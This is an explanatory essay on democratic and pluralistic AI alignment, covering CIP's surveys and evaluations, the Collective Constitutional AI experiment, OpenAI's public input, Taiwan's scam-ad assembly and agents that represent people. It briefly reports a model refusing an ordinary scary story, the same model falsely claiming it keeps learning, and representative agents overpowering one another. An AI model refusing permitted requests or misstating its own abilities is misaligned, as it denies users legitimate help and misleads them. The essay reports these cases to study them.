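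When Hadfield divided the world by country, gender and age, Global Dialogues scored between 0.33 and 0.36. Even a perfectly allocated sample of 1,000 could score only about 0.79, because 1,000 people can't fill all the groups. On average, a round was equivalent to about 189 answers from a balanced sample, which implies a margin of error of roughly seven points either way. The World Values Survey, a much larger academic project, scored lower, at about 0.20, because each wave covers fewer countries. But a wave was equivalent to about 5,700 answers, so it measures opinion much more precisely in the countries it covers.

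Weighting can't correct for who joins an online panel. People who answer surveys on the internet probably use chatbots more than other people do, so the 42.8% figure is probably too high for the world as a whole. Seger and colleagues raise a political version of this problem, which is that people who volunteer for a process have a weaker claim to speak for everyone else than people chosen by a representative lottery.

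### Local knowledge and Weval

In the talk, Siddarth used an Indian law on ultrasounds as an example of local knowledge that central rules miss. India bans using scans to find out the sex of a fetus, because some families abort girls. Siddarth, who described the law more loosely, said that language models now make it easy to get around, and that this had already caused public health problems without outsiders noticing. She gave no figures, but the oversight is plausible, since a tester in California would probably see a question about a scan as an ordinary medical request.

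A developer that knows about the law can write a rule for India without giving Indians any say over the model. The example is therefore good evidence for collecting information locally, but weaker evidence for letting local people decide.

Weval, CIP's evaluation platform, can serve both purposes. It lets people without technical training, such as doctors and civic groups, write test questions and the criteria for a good answer. Before Sri Lanka's 2025 local elections, CIP and local organizations used it to ask models practical questions about voting. Most models gave generic, irrelevant answers, often even when the question included the local context. Twenty medical professionals reviewed the questions for a test of health advice in three Indian languages.

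Another project tried to define political bias in the United States. About 1,000 liberals, moderates and conservatives helped produce 400 prompts and 107 criteria, and CIP reports over 70% agreement across the political groups on what counts as bias. The participants supplied a standard as well as facts. The result is encouraging, although people who agree that an AI should seek the truth can still disagree about which answers are true.

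CIP says these evaluations influenced how labs tuned and released their models in 2025. A poor score might embarrass a company or put off a government buyer, but the company can still ignore it. The tests also need a reliable grader, and CIP has warned that language models are fragile and prone to bias when they judge other models' answers.

### Personal agents as democratic infrastructure

Siddarth wants people to have more bargaining power as well as more input. In the FAR.AI talk, she proposed treating personal AI agents, which act on one person's behalf, as part of democratic infrastructure. She wants these agents to help people "choose, negotiate and exit". For example, if a landlord's software rejects a tenant, the tenant's own agent could challenge the decision or find a better offer.

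Siddarth thinks this will require tests of whether an agent is faithful to its user's preferences, easy ways to check it, and ways for agents to coordinate. She said that interactions will grow exponentially with the number of agents. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of agents, which is slower than exponential but still fast. A hundred agents can form 4,950 pairs, and a thousand can form 499,500.

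CIP has begun testing whether models can predict how different groups answered Global Dialogues, and in 2026 it planned to make these tests a standard part of evaluating agents. A model that predicts the average answer of young Kenyan women may still misrepresent a particular young Kenyan woman, so a personal agent will need a separate test.

Loyal agents also don't resolve conflicts between their users. Siddarth said on the podcast that she expects good personal agents to arrive eventually but is less sure that anyone will build systems to settle trade-offs between groups. This was one of her reasons for developing community models.

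### What if a community's values are illiberal?

The ultrasound law exists because some families want to know a fetus's sex so they can avoid having a daughter. An AI that just followed those families' values would help them. Andy Masley gives an American example in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, an essay that does not name Siddarth or CIP. More Americans have a positive opinion of Jefferson Davis, the president of the slaveholding Confederacy, than a negative one. Masley is glad that the main chatbots disagree with that positive view, and he expects that models would become much more conservative if people voted on the models' values.

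He also quotes an interview in which Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, described Google's attempt to create an outside ethics board. One of its nine members was the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, whose remarks about gay and transgender people had angered campaigners. Several members resigned under pressure, and the board collapsed within about a week. If AI researchers share power with the public, some of the people they share it with will hold views that many researchers find offensive.

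Siddarth partly accepts this drawback. On the podcast she said she wants to "trust people's choices for themselves and their communities", although this means "swallowing a lot of downsides". The 2021 paper made human rights the limit, but human rights are a single standard for every community, and somebody has to write and interpret that standard.

A pluralist can reply that this standard is much thinner than a full theory of human values, and that people from many cultures wrote it. No country voted against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, though eight abstained. Companies also have to set limits somewhere, and human rights law has a better claim to legitimacy than a policy written by one of their own teams.

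Interpreting human rights is the harder part. The UN's Convention on the Rights of the Child protects both a child's privacy and parents' right to guide their children, so it doesn't settle what a chatbot should tell a teenager who is hiding a relationship from religious parents. The United States, home to most of the leading labs, has never ratified it. Siddarth acknowledged on the podcast that some problems need "higher levels of federation" than a community. Setting the limits of human rights is one of these problems, and her account of federated values doesn't yet include an institution to do it.

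### Does collective control override individual choice?

Masley mainly objects to what he calls "homogenizing democracy", which looks for the values of the good majority and imposes them on everyone. He imagines a town, 80% Catholic and 10% Muslim, that votes on everything anyone builds there. The Muslims want to buy land for a mosque, but they would probably lose the vote. He thinks making private chatbots represent the majority's opinions would be a similar mistake. He does support democratic control where AI threatens to concentrate power or create dangerous weapons.

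CIP's methods give minorities some protection. Polis's group-aware consensus, for example, would give a ban on the mosque a low score, because the Muslims would reject it. But permission to build it would also score badly, because most Catholics would oppose it. The Muslims would then get their mosque if people may build whatever the town hasn't forbidden, but not if they need the town's approval. The outcome would depend on this default, and with a chatbot, the company sets the default.

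Masley would prefer communities with radically different views to have their own powerful models, which is close to what CIP tried with its community models. Agnew and Siddarth also kept individual conversations private, so members shared control only of the model's general behavior. This helps the Muslims in a Catholic town, but a teenager in a religious household may have no say in which community's model the family uses. Siddarth's emphasis on exit is relevant to such cases. She said on the podcast that a genuine choice requires competition, low switching costs, and the time and information to choose, and few chatbot users have all of these.

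Until they do, most people will use a general model with its default values. Masley says he isn't especially bothered that those values are more liberal than the public's. Siddarth thinks the problem would be the same if the values were more conservative, because a few people at the company would still have chosen them for everyone else.

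## What happened when the public was asked?

In 2023, CIP and Anthropic asked roughly a thousand Americans to write rules for a chatbot, then trained a model on the answers. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe the experiment in *Collective Constitutional AI* and believe it produced the first language model trained on principles collected from the public. Siddarth, one of the paper's seven authors, led the work jointly with Saffron Huang and with Liane Lovitt and Deep Ganguli of Anthropic. Siddarth and Huang ran the public consultation, and Anthropic trained the models.

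### From 1,002 people to 75 principles

A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults to match the country's adult population by age, gender, income and geography, though its tools did not allow matching by race. The researchers admitted only people who had recently read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because trial runs without this filter had produced a lot of nonsense. They assumed the filter would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But many people who have heard of ChatGPT never discuss it, so the sample probably leaned toward people interested in AI.

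Participants used a version of Polis that made them vote on 30 statements before adding their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with, seven of them inspired by the constitution Anthropic had written for Claude. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. CIP then removed statements that were duplicates, nonsensical, offensive, irrelevant or technically impossible to follow, which left 275. It removed "The AI should report illegal activity", for example, because a chatbot had no way to do so. An AI agent with access to email now does, so a moderator today would have a harder time justifying that removal.

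Polis divided the participants into two opinion groups, A and B, and the researchers ranked the statements by group-aware consensus, which multiplies the estimated probability of agreement in each group:

*P*(agree | A) × *P*(agree | B)

To decide how many statements to keep, the researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution and took the public's highest-scoring statements until they also had 95, which put the cutoff score at 0.723. They wanted a document similar to one they knew worked in training, but this choice meant that the length of Anthropic's list determined the length of the public's.

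Polis's report shows 708 people in group A and 386 in group B. Suppose all of them vote on two statements:

| | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Overall support | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | 100% | 60% | 85.9% | 0.60 | Fails |
| Statement 2 | 85% | 86% | 85.4% | 0.731 | Passes |

Statement 1 has slightly more support overall, but fails because many people in the smaller group reject it. No statement can pass if fewer than 72.3% of either group agree, even if the other group is unanimous.

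The two groups add up to 1,094 people, not 1,002. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), Anthropic's blog post about the experiment, explains that the picture of the groups shows the raw data, before the researchers removed invalid participants.

A cutoff with three decimal places is also more precise than the votes justify. The 38,252 votes average about 139 for each of the 275 statements, and group B would have cast about 49 of those. If 86% of 49 people agree, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so whether a statement near the cutoff got in depended partly on chance.

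Finally, the researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, producing a constitution of 75 principles. "AI should be respectful", for example, became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Merging prevented repeated ideas from getting extra weight, but it discarded evidence about what people cared about most. Ten statements about bias and objectivity became four principles. Anthropic said it was not sure it had made the right trade-off.

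About half of the concepts in the public's constitution were also in Anthropic's. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described behavior to encourage than behavior to avoid.

### How the two models compared

In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method, a model writes two responses to a prompt and another model picks the one that better fits a principle from the constitution. The chatbot then learns from many such choices. The researchers trained one model on the public's constitution and a "standard" model on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. They also compared both with Claude Instant 1.2, a released model of the same size, to check that the training had worked.

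| Test | Public model | Standard model | Claude Instant 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language understanding (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% | 73.2% |
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% | 86.4% |
| Helpfulness (Elo points) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 | 0 |
| Harmlessness (Elo points) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 | 0 |

The public model was about as capable and helpful as the standard one. Elo points, which come from chess, turn people's choices between two models into a rating. The standard model's 22-point lead on harmlessness was only just statistically significant, and means that raters would prefer it about 53% of the time. (The paper's table labels this row "harmfulness", which would reverse the result, but its text describes a harmlessness score.)

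The clearest difference was in social bias. The researchers used a test called BBQ, which asks questions without giving enough information to answer them. For example, it might mention an old man and a young man and ask which of them is forgetful. A model shows bias if it picks the answer that fits the stereotype. The public model was less biased than the standard model in all nine categories, with the largest improvements for disability and physical appearance. Anthropic called the overall difference "clear but small". The paper shows these scores only as a chart. The public's emphasis on accessibility may explain the result for disability. Its emphasis on impartiality may also have helped, since the correct answer in this test is that nobody can tell.

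None of these tests directly measures whether the public model follows the public's principles, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. They offer examples instead, and some are persuasive. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why it was real, while the standard model said it had no view on such "controversial claims". The public model also refused to tell a scary story about death. This fits the principle "Choose the response that is least scary", but the people who voted for that principle probably did not want to ban ghost stories.

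Other examples are less reassuring. The researchers showed the public model its own principle against giving information without high confidence, and counted the reply as agreement. But the model added that withholding or qualifying information because of low confidence "could limit transparency", which contradicts the principle. Asked whether it could learn new things, the model said it was continuously learning and got smarter with more data. That answer fits a principle about showing improvement, but it was false, and the same constitution repeatedly calls for honesty.

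The experiment had practical problems too. The researchers trained both models on the same set of prompts, which Anthropic later called "likely a mistake" because some of the public's principles may not have applied to any of those prompts. An early version answered "hey" by apologizing for its previous harmful responses, because the training rewarded harmlessness too heavily. The team doubted that it could have trained the models without close help from the method's inventors, which is discouraging for any community that wants to train a model this way without a company.

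### How plural was the result?

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, a paper on pluralistic alignment, distinguish three ways for a model to be pluralistic:

- **Overton pluralism:** the model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. (The "Overton window" is the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable.)
- **Steerable pluralism:** the model can faithfully adopt a particular perspective, such as that of a religion or a school of philosophy.
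- **Distributional pluralism:** the model gives each answer as often as a given population does. If 60% of Americans say yes to a question, so does the model 60% of the time.

The public's constitution encourages Overton pluralism, since it calls for information that "reflects all sides of a situation" and for responses that acknowledge more than one correct answer. The researchers did not test how well the model did this, nor did they try to make it steerable. A developer could repeat the process with another community, but the result would be a second model with its own single set of principles.

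On distributional pluralism, the public model did slightly worse than the standard one. When the researchers gave both models questions from American opinion surveys, the public model's answers were two to three percentage points less representative of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal, apparently because it more often declined to give an opinion. Consulting a representative public therefore did not produce a model that represented the public's range of opinion. This isn't necessarily a failure, because people may want a chatbot to keep quiet about questions they would happily answer themselves, and Sorensen and colleagues point out that a model that copies a population's opinions will copy the harmful ones.

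Huang and colleagues were encouraged by how little the participants disagreed, and they suggest that public participation in AI could transcend partisan divides. They measured polarization as 1 − |share who agree − share who disagree|, so a statement with 85% agreeing and 10% disagreeing scores 0.25, which was the median. However, some of the 75 principles were easy to agree with. Few people would vote against choosing "the response that has the most good qualities", for example.

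The method also removed statements on which people disagreed. The researchers had marked eight of their 21 opening statements as potentially controversial, and only one of these, against endorsing conspiracy theories, has a clear counterpart in the final constitution. A statement putting the common good above individual rights and another putting individual liberty above collective welfare both failed for lack of consensus between the two groups.

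The public's constitution includes principles that the model should encourage "the common good" and respect "human autonomy". People accepted both values but disagreed about which should come first. If a user asks whether a town should require vaccinations, the model has to weigh one against the other, and the constitution gives no rule for doing so. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model. This is a serious omission for a project that began from the view that values conflict.

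### Majority rule and interpretation

In *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024), the legal scholar Nicholas Caputo objects that the method selects principles by majority vote, even where substantial minorities disagree, and that it leaves the model to interpret those principles. He repeats the first objection in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) and adds that constitutional law exists partly to protect minorities from majorities.

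The formula partly answers the first objection. Under simple majority rule, the 708 people in group A could have passed anything. Group-aware consensus gave group B, with about 35% of the participants, an effective veto. But only groups that the clustering algorithm finds get this protection. Suppose a religious minority makes up 10% of each group, and all of its members reject a statement that everyone else supports. The statement scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and passes easily. A veto also can't get a minority something that others oppose, such as the mosque in Masley's town. The opening statement about prioritizing marginalized communities did not make it into the constitution.

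His second objection is stronger. Caputo borrows an example from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but less clearly covers bicycles or an ambulance responding to a heart attack. Courts settle such cases one at a time, and their decisions gradually clarify the rule. The public's constitution has no such decisions to clarify it. Under it, a model should respect privacy and be honest, but people who accept both principles would apply them differently to a teenager's secret relationship. The model's odd claim that it was always learning shows how far its interpretation can drift from what voters probably meant.

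Caputo proposes that when someone supports a principle, a language model should generate examples of how it might apply, and the person should say which ones match what they meant. People who support different principles may still agree about a particular case. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an "incompletely theorized agreement", and it suits pluralism because nobody has to give up their underlying values. Caputo concedes that the proposal is untested, and that models may generate mostly typical examples when the unusual ones matter most. Huang and colleagues also suggest asking people in future to judge particular cases.

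### What the companies did with the answers

The researchers told participants that by voting they would "play a part in the decision-making processes at a leading AI lab". No company appears to have released a model trained on the full public constitution. Anthropic took one principle from the experiment for Claude 3 in 2024, which encourages respect for disability rights. Many of the public's other ideas were already in Anthropic's constitution, but Anthropic did not add similar principles to reflect the main differences, such as the public's greater emphasis on objectivity. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (Peter and Devlin, 2025) uses this as an example of participation that is only consultative, in which people give their opinions but have no power over the final model.

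Anthropic has since written a much longer constitution. According to ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*, the company had help from outside experts in fields such as law, psychology and philosophy. Experts may notice problems that a survey would miss, but nobody chose them to represent the public.

In June 2023, CIP worked with OpenAI on a pilot in which Americans ranked the risks of AI that concerned them most. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the company later asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave, and compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out the behavior it wants. Participants largely agreed with the document, and OpenAI adopted some changes where they did not. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes such public feedback as a continuing investment.

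OpenAI's approach brings public input into its products more directly, because it changes the document the company uses. But starting from a company's document may limit what people think to ask for, whereas Polis let participants propose rules that nobody at Anthropic had written. Each company decided which of the public's suggestions to accept.

### Taiwan's assembly on scam advertisements

Governments can give a public process more authority than a company can. In the DeepMind talk, Tang describes how the assembly held with CIP tackled investment scams in Taiwan that used deepfakes of famous people, such as Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang. The organizers sent out 200,000 text invitations, and anyone could use Polis to help set the agenda. Then 447 citizens, chosen to reflect the population, met at 44 online tables of about ten people each. AI assistants transcribed and facilitated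 the discussions, and language models combined the tables' proposals as they went along.

The proposals included:

- requiring digital signatures on advertisements
- making platforms jointly liable for the full amount that victims lost
- slowing down connections to platforms that did not comply

The final package had over 85% support across party lines, and Tang says the legislature passed amendments within months. Taiwan now requires advertisers on social media to verify their real names. Tang believed that in 2025 it was probably the only country with such comprehensive rules.

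This is an organizer's account, and it doesn't establish how much the assembly influenced the legislature. The topic also made agreement unusually easy, since almost everyone opposes scams and the participants only had to agree on a remedy. Still, they discussed the trade-offs with one another, which the Americans in the Anthropic experiment couldn't do, and the result was a law that companies had to obey. However, the law governs advertising and leaves developers to decide how their AI models behave.

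### Could AI agents take part for us?

An assembly takes up a lot of people's time, and companies may be unwilling to share confidential information with its members. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested an alternative in which a "pluralistic agent" interviews a person about an issue, then represents that person in a discussion with other agents.

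The researchers, from Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, first tried this with simulated people and open-ended policy statements. The agents agreed at the first opportunity and the simulated people were easily satisfied, a result similar to the easy consensus in the Anthropic experiment. So the researchers switched to a task with unavoidable trade-offs, in which each group had to divide a fixed budget among four priorities, such as limits on government surveillance and personal ownership of data.

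They then recruited 746 Americans, who each tried three processes in random order. In one, participants discussed the budget themselves with four AI agents. In another, a pluralistic agent represented them. In the third, a single AI interviewed them and wrote the budget on its own. Their average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for taking part directly, 6.9 for the pluralistic agent and 6.1 for the single AI.

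The paper's main result is that pluralistic agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct participation, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The satisfaction figure comes from a questionnaire given after each process. The agents closed about 58% of that gap when participants compared all three processes at the end, and only about 40% in ratings given during the discussions. The direct discussion included no other humans, so the experiment did not compare agents with a real assembly. Participants split evenly when asked to imagine choosing between the two.

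People also have less chance to change their minds when an agent speaks for them. Participants' own preferred budgets moved by an average of 13.9 percentage points after an agent represented them, compared with 15.4 after a direct discussion. That gap is small, but some participants noticed other differences, and one complained that their agent "was steamrolled".

The agents' influence was unequal, too. In 5,947 discussions among agents representing simulated people, agents moved the final budget closer to their person's wishes if they wrote longer messages, were less cooperative, stated their preferences in numbers or spoke later. Agents based on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those based on Mistral Large had the least. Anthis and colleagues suggest giving every agent the same number of turns. That would stop an agent from dominating by speaking more often, but people with better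 models would still have an advantage.
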